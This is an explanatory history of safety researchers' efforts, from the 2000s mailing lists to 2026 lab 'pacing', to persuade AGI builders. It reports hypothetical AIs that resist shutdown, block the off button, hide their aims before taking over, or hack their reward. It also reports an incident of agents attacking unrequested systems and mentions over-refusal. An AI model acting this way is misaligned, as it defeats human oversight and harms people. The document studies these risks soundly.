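# How safety-minded researchers have tried to persuade capability-focused AI builders

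## Who was trying to persuade whom, and what counts as success?

Since about 2000, a small but growing number of safety-minded researchers have believed that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm, and have tried to change how others build it. Their main aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether they work inside or outside the companies that build it. They have tried to persuade capability-focused builders, whose main aim is to make AI systems more capable, whatever they think about the risks. Many of these builders want to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. By the 2020s, the builders who mattered most worked at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

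### Why some people expect a catastrophe

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work would design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces how later writers built on this argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes to the goal, because doing so helps it reach that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. He also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. This would mean that a more intelligent machine won't necessarily be kinder.

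Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard partly because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing the goals in by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place.

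This kind of error is harmless in a game, but safety-minded researchers fear it in a system that can resist correction. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to defeat human oversight and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy the system with enough access to do damage.

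Experts disagree about all of this. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found only early signs of the relevant abilities, mostly in laboratory tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that August, still treats assessing this risk as closer to prediction than to empirical science. So for most of the period since 2000, safety-minded researchers were asking builders to make sacrifices now for protection against systems that nobody had yet built.

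### Why builders disagreed, or built anyway

Some builders think the argument is wrong. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has no worries about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He gave his reasons in Seoul in October 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun said that outside mathematics and software, present systems mostly replay knowledge people have already gathered. He argued that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no machine will suddenly overpower humanity, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in his interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*.

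Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues that labs already have a strong commercial incentive to align their agents, because people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg regards this incentive, together with legal liability, as the best safeguard. The argument is strongest for faults that customers can see, and weaker for those that stay hidden until after the sale or mostly harm other people.

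Other builders may not have encountered the argument in detail. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine-learning training or experience. He found that their views fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought that people generally overstate them. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least worried respondents tended to know the least about such ideas.

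Field infers that explaining the basic concepts better would help. He may be right, but the survey can't establish this, because people who already worry have more reason to read the literature. The sample is also limited. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and only around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

One of his questions shows how the two sides talk past each other. About 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Safety researchers have a technical reply, which Burden summarises. A system that maximises a score has reason to resist being switched off if shutdown scores too low, and reason to provoke its overseers into switching it off if shutdown scores too high. If shutdown scores the same as continuing to run, the system has an incentive to gamble and force a shutdown whenever the gamble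 goes badly. This reply depends on the machine maximising a score, and Burden notes that people are intelligent without doing so.

Other builders accept much of the argument and build anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that holding back would deprive people of cures and growth, or would leave the technology to authoritarian states. His answer is a "race to the top", the theory that a competitive, safety-minded lab pushes its rivals to adopt its safety practices. Competition is another reason builders continue. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

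These differences affect what would persuade each builder. LeCun would need evidence that his picture of the technology is wrong. A builder who agrees about the danger but fears a rival would mostly need some assurance about the rival, rather than another description of the danger.

### The same people on both sides

The two camps overlap so much that the labels describe a person's work at a given time better than they describe the person. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe superhuman AI, and the institute later became a source of warnings. Elon Musk warned about AI, backed the founding of OpenAI in 2015 and by 2026 headed a competing lab. Amodei worked on AI's risks as early as 2016 and then left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Paul Christiano left OpenAI at around the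 same time and started the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report alarm among staff at both companies about their unreleased models.

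Much of the persuasion has therefore happened between colleagues and friends. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a great deal of policy influence for a small group. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) likewise stresses AI researchers' access to top decision-makers, and treats their organising as workers as a second source of influence. A conversation over dinner leaves no record, so public letters probably look more important than they were.

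### What they tried, and what they asked for

Safety-minded researchers have used seven main routes:

- direct argument with the people who build AI, in private or in print;
- technical research that gives builders a usable method, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer;
- founding or joining a lab, to make the decisions oneself or to set an example;
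- open letters;
- published safety frameworks, which are company policies linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply;
- staff protest, including resignation;
- evidence from models, meaning tests or incidents in which a system misbehaves where its builders can see it.

Many safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a model shows a specified capability, specified safeguards will already be in place.

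The requests range from easy to very demanding. A useful measure is the alignment tax, which is the performance, computing, time or money a builder gives up by making a system safe. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes, one where a builder loses nothing by aligning a system and so has no reason not to, and one where alignment makes the system useless. Most real cases presumably lie in between. One loss that users notice directly is over-refusal, when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

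The most demanding requests are to stop or slow down. In a unilateral pause, one developer stops or delays work whatever its rivals do. A coordinated pause is a slowdown that binds several developers at once. In 2026 the milder word "pacing" came into use for this, but people use it for different proposals. Amodei excludes a halt to training or technical progress. He wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A builder can therefore endorse pacing and still reject most of what Lifland wants.

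### Four tests of success

Since a builder can agree warmly and change nothing, agreement is a poor measure. Four questions do better.

1. Did practice change, or only words? Practice means things like a delayed release, staff moved to safety work or outside testers given access. A new policy counts as words until somebody acts on it.
2. Do the timing and the builders' own statements link the change to the attempt? The change should come after the attempt, and there should be some sign that the builders were responding to it.
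3. Did the change last when it became costly? A promise to delay a dangerous model costs nothing until the company has such a model and a competitor is about to ship.
4. Did rivals follow? If the danger is as large as safety-minded researchers think, one careful lab among several careless ones gives limited protection.

The second test is the hardest to apply, because builders are almost always under several pressures at once. In September 2026, the leaders of four big labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that data centres were unpopular, the public was frightened and legislators facing elections in 51 days were looking for ways to crack down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that the consensus followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation and dire public warning.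 Amodei himself named two other causes: the speed at which AI was helping to build its successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. All of these could have contributed, and the timing doesn't show which ones did.

Customers can also discourage safety practices. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges unsettled some of the labs' startup customers. If a lab keeps a safety practice despite customer complaints, that is stronger evidence that it was persuaded than if its customers had demanded the practice.

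Builders' own accounts are of limited help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive thinks the race to the top works. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. He is well placed to see this happen, but he also has an obvious interest in its being true, since it is a large part of the case for Anthropic's existence. He names neither the practices nor the companies in that passage.

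Outsiders suspect that companies calling for a slowdown have other motives. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would show their calls were a bid for regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company asking for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Companies can also have reasons to keep quiet about what influenced them. A company that credits a protest with changing its mind may expect more protests, and one that copies a competitor's safety practice has little reason to credit the competitor.

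Better evidence of persuasion usually comes from checking whether the company had already planned the change, whether its policy repeats a demand that only one group had made, and whether labs that nobody lobbied did the same thing. Statements that embarrass the person making them also deserve more weight than flattering ones.

Suppose a fictional frontier lab, Marlow, drafts an internal plan in January to give outside testers fourteen days with each new model before release. In March, two hundred researchers publish a letter asking for thirty days. In April, a Marlow model leaks customer records, and newspapers cover it for a week. In May, a large bank tells Marlow it will buy only models that outsiders have tested, but doesn't specify how long the testing must last. In June, Marlow announces a thirty-day rule, and its chief executive thanks the researchers for their letter. Testers get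 thirty days with the July model. In October, when a competitor is about to launch, Marlow gives them nine days.

Marlow passes the first test, because testers got access in July. On the second, the letter deserves only part of the credit the chief executive gave it. Marlow was planning outside tests before the letter appeared, and the leak and the bank would both have pushed it toward them too. But the figure of thirty days appears only in the letter, which probably accounts for the sixteen days beyond the original plan. Marlow fails the third test badly, because nine days is less than it had intended before anyone wrote to it.

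For the fourth test, suppose that two rivals also adopt outside testing that summer. One sells to the same bank, which is enough to explain its decision. The other has no such customer and copies Marlow's rule nearly word for word, so the letter may have influenced it through Marlow. We won't know whether that rival will keep the rule until it is in a hurry to launch a model. On this evidence, the letter led to sixteen more days of testing for one model and possibly to a rule at a second company, where it has not yet delayed a launch.

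## What happened when the case was first put directly to AGI builders?

In the early 2000s, the people trying to build AGI and the people who feared it argued on the same few email lists. Both groups were small. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection of posts from one such list, a member tries to name every serious AGI project in the world in a single message. Anyone who wanted to warn these builders could write to them, as Yudkowsky did.

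### Choosing whom to persuade

In October 2000, a member of the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, mentioned two builders who might take safety seriously. They were Marvin Minsky, who had helped found AI as an academic field, and Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI called Webmind.

Minsky had recently attended a talk by Yudkowsky on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that stays benevolent towards people however intelligent it becomes. Minsky's example of the danger was an AI that, when asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, kills everyone to stop them interfering. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) took this as a sign that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far", and decided to disregard him unless something new came up.

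In hindsight this looks like a mistake. Minsky's example is very close to the argument about instrumental convergence that safety-minded researchers later relied on, and AI researchers gave his opinion far more weight than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky had the impression that Minsky didn't want to discuss the matter with anyone, so it may have made little difference.

Goertzel was more approachable. He had read Yudkowsky's design notes and was trading comments with him. He expected machines to gain intelligence slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that they would gain it very fast, or at least that designing for that case made sense.

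Goertzel already had his own doubts that AIs would stay friendly to humans. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (2001), he granted that AIs would probably lack human aggression and jealousy, since they wouldn't evolve by hunting or fighting over mates. But he thought they would come to find each other more interesting than people, and that friendliness to humans might sink to "number 5,347 on their priority list". In experiments with genetic algorithms, programs that evolve solutions by copying and mutating them, he had found that starting conditions mattered little in the long run. He expected the first self-replicating AIs to be friendly but doubted that the 99th generation would be.

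Goertzel already accepted that humans might lose out, but he was less troubled by it. He thought the qualities he valued most in humanity, such as intelligence and compassion, could flourish in post-human life, and he didn't see being human as a virtue in itself.

In 2002 Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to describe the goal system of Novamente, Goertzel's next AI project. Goertzel found that too hard to do in isolation, but he drafted a short section on Friendly AI for his book about the system. Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, explained that programmers could constantly boost a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to treat its other goals as means to it. But he warned that a machine that modifies itself may slightly damage its own judgement of what is friendly, then use that damaged judgement to guide the next modification, so errors can build up. He suspected that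 regular contact with friendly humans might be the only way to prevent this, and admitted that it might not work. The section shows that Yudkowsky had influenced what Goertzel wrote, but it isn't evidence that he had changed how Goertzel built anything.

### The AIXI challenge

The two men had their fullest argument on the AGI mailing list in 2003. The surviving copy is undated, but the exchange took place after 9 January, because *Re: Friendliness toward humans* (Heflin, 2003), an earlier message on the list, quotes an email from that day.

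Yudkowsky began by summarising Goertzel's view as being that nobody can work out AI morality in advance. Programmers have to learn it by raising a young AI, and an informal theory is enough to start with. Goertzel called this almost a good summary, and added that he wasn't sure an informal theory would be enough to finish with.

Yudkowsky replied that AI morality had no significant chance of going right by accident. He also warned of what he called silent catastrophic failure. A builder with the wrong theory might see the AI learn everything as expected until it became far more intelligent than people and wiped them out as a side effect.

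To test whether Goertzel could spot such a failure, Yudkowsky proposed trying his strategy on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) starts from decision theory, which specifies how an agent should act if it knows the probability of everything its environment might do. Real agents don't know these probabilities, so AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

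Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80% likely. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and the longer one predicts no reward, pressing the lever is worth 0.8. If only the longer program predicts a reward for pulling a cord, and that reward is 2, pulling the cord is worth 0.4, so AIXI presses the lever. No real computer could run AIXI. Even AIXItl, a version that considers only programs of limited length and running time, is far too slow to be practical, because it tries them all.

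AIXI appealed to Yudkowsky because it is completely defined. When he found a flaw in someone's planned system, the builder could always promise a feature that would fix it, but nobody could do that with AIXI. He asked whether Goertzel would count it as a "practice loss" if he could show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity and that Goertzel hadn't noticed. Goertzel wouldn't have to stop work on Novamente, only to admit that he wasn't yet ready to try to create an AI more intelligent than people.

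Goertzel declined the challenge. He hadn't thought hard about AIXI, was typing between other tasks, and had to leave in half an hour for a funding meeting. He argued that anything he missed in a spare moment was weak evidence of what his team would miss in Novamente, which they understood far better. He also doubted that anyone knew enough to write a systematic theory of AI morality, or even to say whether one was needed. He expected to find out by experimenting with AGI systems, and thought mathematical theory would become really useful only alongside practical work.

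Yudkowsky answered that builders can't learn from experience whether they need a theory if experience doesn't reveal the failure they should fear. He imagined a programmer who thinks morality is enlightened self-interest and that AIs improve slowly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, teaches it that cooperation pays, and punishes it when it misbehaves. It behaves well, as predicted. Eventually it works out that a superintelligence gains more by using people's matter for computing than by trading with them. The AI hides this, offers the programmer a wonderful new antibiotic, and asks for permission to experiment with protein synthesis. Within a year it has turned the solar system into computing material.

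He was not optimistic that such stories would work. He wanted builders to feel afraid of getting it badly wrong, but admitted, "I don't know how to make people feel that." One idea was to convince everyone except the builder, who might then worry enough about his reputation to develop a proper theory.

Goertzel had a good reason to remain unconvinced. He objected that nothing Yudkowsky had published showed that AI morality couldn't go right by accident, and Yudkowsky agreed. The conclusion came from a theory that Yudkowsky hadn't written down and said would take a book to explain. He asked Goertzel to treat him as a distant expert, checking the conclusions that could be explained and then deciding how far to trust the rest. Goertzel had less reason to defer to him than to a physicist, because Goertzel was an AI researcher himself and Yudkowsky had no record of building such systems.

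AIXI didn't settle the disagreement either. Yudkowsky later said that AIXI would kill its user to keep its own reward button pressed. Hutter accepted that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, but thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward channel, for roughly the same reason most people avoid hard drugs. Besides, a formal proof that AIXI acts against people's wishes would need a formal statement of those wishes, which nobody had.

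### Hibbard's political objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought Yudkowsky was talking to the wrong people. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would own the computers powerful enough to make those ideas dangerous. Companies would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs political and military goals. He believed only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone else, through regulation and an agency to monitor development. A week later, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) recommended public monitoring of the people who teach young AIs, with the kind of screening used for people who control major weapons.

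Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that the danger was of someone destroying the world by accident, since few people want to destroy it. He argued that anyone foolish enough to build a superintelligence for profit would lose control of it before making any money. He knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. He saw no chance of forcing Friendly AI on builders who opposed it, because he would be astonished if he could get people to understand the method even with their wholehearted cooperation.

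Hibbard and Yudkowsky had each found a weakness in the other's plan. A regulator can't enforce a safety method that doesn't exist, and Yudkowsky admitted that his own was incomplete. But a method wouldn't help much if companies had strong reasons to ignore it. Hibbard was also right about who would own the systems, since by the 2020s the most capable models belonged mainly to very large companies. Yudkowsky relied on persuading a few brilliant individuals and gave little thought to what their employers would want.

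Yudkowsky and Hibbard were still arguing in 2006. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could answer any objection by appealing to a different algorithm that somehow lacked the problem. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that Yudkowsky hadn't demonstrated a general problem.

### The "Scary Idea"

Despite their disagreements, Goertzel and the Singularity Institute worked together for a while. In 2008 the institute helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and he took the title of Director of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed. The relationship cooled when the institute changed leaders.

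In 2010, people influenced by the institute left many comments on Goertzel's blog saying they hoped his project would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust. In an essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he responded by attacking what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

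Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this claim, so he put one together himself:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that gets them roughly right may soon lose them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
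- If that happens without a provably friendly design, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist.

He accepted that the conclusion would follow. He found the claim about random minds plausible, and rejected or doubted the rest. Human values had changed a great deal over history and seemed to him fairly robust. He thought sudden self-improvement was possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He expected the path to that point to be fairly gradual.

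He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because any proof would depend on current physics, which might change, and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody had. He said his own theoretical design, GOLEM, came closer than anything the institute had published but needed far too much computing power to be practical. He preferred to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue or pause.

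This reply is stronger on proof than on timing. Hardly anyone can promise a mathematical guarantee about a machine acting in the real world, and demanding one made the institute's position easy to reject. But Goertzel's plan works only if early systems reveal the problems that later ones will have, which Yudkowsky had denied in 2003. In support, Goertzel offered only his expectation that progress would be gradual, with no way to check it in advance.

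The request was also much larger than the one he had refused in 2003. He noted that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should stop building AGI and publishing theories of how to build it. He refused because he thought advanced AI might be humanity's best hope of curing diseases and surviving the dangers of other technologies, and that humanity wouldn't voluntarily halt technological progress.

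Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, tried a gentler approach in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with what the two agreed on, which was that AGI was likely this century, that it might destroy humanity, and that making it go well would take careful effort. Muehlhauser suspected that they differed about how to reason, and defended methods based on logic, probability theory and decision theory. Goertzel replied that the mathematical case for these methods assumes unlimited computing power, and that the methods had no practical track record. Muehlhauser said that limited minds could still approximate the ideal.

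The conversation then moved on to consciousness, the philosophy of science and psychic phenomena, which Goertzel suspected were real. Agreement on any of these topics seems unlikely to have changed his work. A reader of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* saw a related problem and asked people to stop citing the orthogonality thesis when trying to convince AI researchers. Researchers could accept the thesis in theory and still doubt that anyone would build a machine with terrible goals.

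### Tallinn, Karnofsky and Amodei

The argument had more success with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had co-founded Skype. In May 2011 he defended the institute in a call with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei. Tallinn estimated at least a 10% chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster, and he compared the work to defusing a bomb (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*).

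Amodei questioned the bomb comparison, saying that there might be no bomb, or that it might look different from what people imagined, in which case trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky compared designing safety tools so early to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also saw little sign of technical credentials at the institute, and thought that a team with real insight into AGI should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better translation software. Tallinn vouched for the staff's intelligence, and said that someone looking for a cure for a terminal disease shouldn't have to sell by-products.

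Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email, which Karnofsky found more productive. Karnofsky described an AI that works like Google Maps, giving directions that a person can choose whether to follow. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he hadn't considered, but objected that someone could connect a simple program that repeatedly asks the system how to reach a goal and carries out the answers, turning the harmless adviser into an agent. Karnofsky agreed that such a system would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to take over the world, and thought research on friendliness would do little to prevent that.

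Tallinn and Karnofsky both learned something from the exchange, unlike the people in most of the mailing-list arguments. Tallinn was a successful technologist and argued politely, but he didn't persuade Karnofsky that the institute's work was useful.

### The 2013 strategy meeting

By 2013 the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Yudkowsky no longer expected to persuade most builders. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of a 2013 meeting between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching a random AGI project decades from now and handing it results that would make its system safe. He said a project would need to design for safety from the start, and that MIRI was mainly gathering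 people to do research rather than to influence others.

Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for one small team, and wanted it to become an academic field like string theory. He urged MIRI to convince people in Steinhardt's field that the danger was real and that they should be careful and work on it. Muehlhauser replied that engaging academics was already a large part of his job, and that he and Karnofsky probably disagreed only about which academics to approach.

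Yudkowsky thought AI researchers probably wouldn't accept the orthogonality thesis, and certainly not the claim that getting human values 90% right could lose nearly all of what matters. Amodei expected them to accept the basic logic of the arguments if someone described it plainly. Yudkowsky had recently tried something similar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the conversation soon turned to letting AIs go their own way, like grown-up children.

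Yudkowsky also had gaps in his knowledge of the people he hoped to reach. When he suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt added that Yudkowsky seemed to judge people's ability to work on Friendly AI by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious. Yudkowsky could see why it looked that way, but he thought people really were inventing safety schemes without asking how they might fail.

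Late in the meeting, they discussed how to get researchers to work on safety. Amodei recommended explaining in ordinary English why the problems mattered and trusting people to continue on their own. Yudkowsky didn't expect that to work, and thought he had to define a problem precisely enough for someone else to make progress on it. Steinhardt agreed that this would attract more people, because it would be like doing most of the research and letting them finish it and publish a paper.

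Yudkowsky then gave the example of designing an agent that has no reason to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly checks an input and stops whenever it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a fact about the computer, not about the agent's goals. His agent's goal was to stack red blocks as high as possible, which gave it the familiar reason to resist being switched off. Steinhardt proposed maximising the agent's goal on condition that it always obeys the off signal. Yudkowsky replied that the agent would then put its hand between the person and the button so that the signal never came.

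Steinhardt agreed that it would. He now understood the problem and thought it important, but he thought several others had to come first. They ended by agreeing to keep breaking the large problem into smaller ones until somebody could solve one. Steinhardt hadn't accepted Yudkowsky's picture of AI, but agreeing on this method didn't require him to.

### Why so few builders changed course

None of these conversations led an AGI builder to delay or stop a project, as far as the surviving messages show. Part of the reason was that Yudkowsky asked people to rely on a theory they couldn't read, but Goertzel remained unconvinced in 2010, when he had much more to read. The demand to stop is also only a partial explanation, because in 2003 Yudkowsky had asked only for an admission, and Goertzel refused. The institute's low standing gave builders a reason not to spend time on its arguments, but Tallinn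 had a much better reputation and had little more success persuading Karnofsky and Amodei.

The lack of a test that both sides accepted probably mattered most. Yudkowsky's central claim was that a dangerous AI might look fine until it was too late, so a builder whose system looked fine had no new reason to worry. Goertzel wanted to wait for experimental results, but Yudkowsky thought everyone would die in the experiment that settled the question.

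The warnings did reach some people. Tallinn said the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, which is good evidence that it changed his mind. He was soon talking to AI developers himself, and found that they weren't necessarily aware of the issue. He quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn didn't say whether Looks had changed his own work.

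Others from these conversations soon had more influence over AI than anyone at MIRI. Shane Legg, who had joined the AIXI discussion in 2003, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In 2016, Amodei and Steinhardt helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which gave machine-learning researchers problems they could start on without first agreeing that AI might end the world.

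## Did the warnings restrain builders or inspire new labs?

The clearest effect of the early warnings was that some people who believed them started AGI labs. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders or early backers who thought advanced AI might be catastrophic and hoped that a careful lab could build it first or influence the others. In one respect this was a sensible response to the failures on the mailing lists, since someone who runs a lab can take precautions without another builder's agreement. But each new lab was a new competitor, and it needed money, computers and staff from people who didn't necessarily share its founders' worries.

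### DeepMind's first investors

Shane Legg was working on the theory of general intelligence before most of the warnings existed. In 1996 he wrote a master's thesis on Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, which gives more weight to shorter programs. According to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*, he later worked for Goertzel's startup Webmind, helped Goertzel popularise the term AGI, and wrote a doctoral thesis under Hutter. The Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work.

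In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century, and that December he gave 2028 as the mean of his forecast for human-level AGI. By then he had co-founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Hassabis hoped to make AGI safe by gathering the best developers into a single team, something like the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have to race.

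DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through the Singularity Institute. At its Singularity Summit in San Francisco in 2010, they sought out Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and one of the institute's main donors. Hassabis got his attention by talking about chess. Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million the company raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article from The Economist's magazine *1843*.

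Thiel wanted AGI sooner. At the previous year's summit he had said his biggest fear about the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours, was that it would take too long to arrive. In 2011 Tallinn praised the summit to Karnofsky as a place to spread the institute's ideas about safety. The 2010 summit had also put an AGI lab in touch with Thiel.

Tallinn invested for the opposite reason. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he was a sceptic until he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in March 2009. He then invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". In his published 2011 conversation with Karnofsky, he said he expected important insights about AGI to come from neuroscientists and AGI startups, and that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not; DeepMind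 was both an AGI startup and a safety-conscious research group.

Jaan Tallinn's fund joined DeepMind's second and third investment rounds and acquired about 1% of the company. *Jaan Tallinn*, a short profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, confirms that he also became a director. A director can raise concerns in private, but a 1% shareholder can't insist on much. Replacing other investors' money also achieves little unless the company gives the concerned investor some say in return.

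### The ethics board

DeepMind soon needed more money than its early backers would provide. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing further because he found it too expensive and, strangely for the time, too mainstream. Musk tried to buy the company. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down after concluding that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google credibly promised enough computing power and bought DeepMind in January 2014.

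The founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. According to Futurism's summary of the *1843* article, Hassabis and his original team would control the board, rather than Google. On paper, this was a major concession. Google wanted the company badly, and the founders used that moment to seek a say over what Google might later do with AGI.

It is much harder to find anything the board did. Google didn't publish a list of members, and no public account describes a project that the board stopped or delayed. DeepMind did hold a meeting of outside safety advisers in 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, and both then backed OpenAI, which launched that December. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis felt double-crossed because they had listened to DeepMind's plans and used what they heard to compete with it.

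DeepMind's leaders spent several years asking Google for a more independent legal structure. Suleyman had pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board, but the reviewer of Mallaby's book thinks he lacked the political skill to get what he wanted. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting DeepMind independence. In 2023, with ChatGPT threatening its business, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. The founders probably had the most bargaining power before they signed the sale, because afterwards they depended on Google for their computers and salaries.

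### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and suggested that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, shows how a warning can turn into a reason to build. Altman accepted that the technology was dangerous, assumed that it was coming, and concluded that the main question was who would control it.

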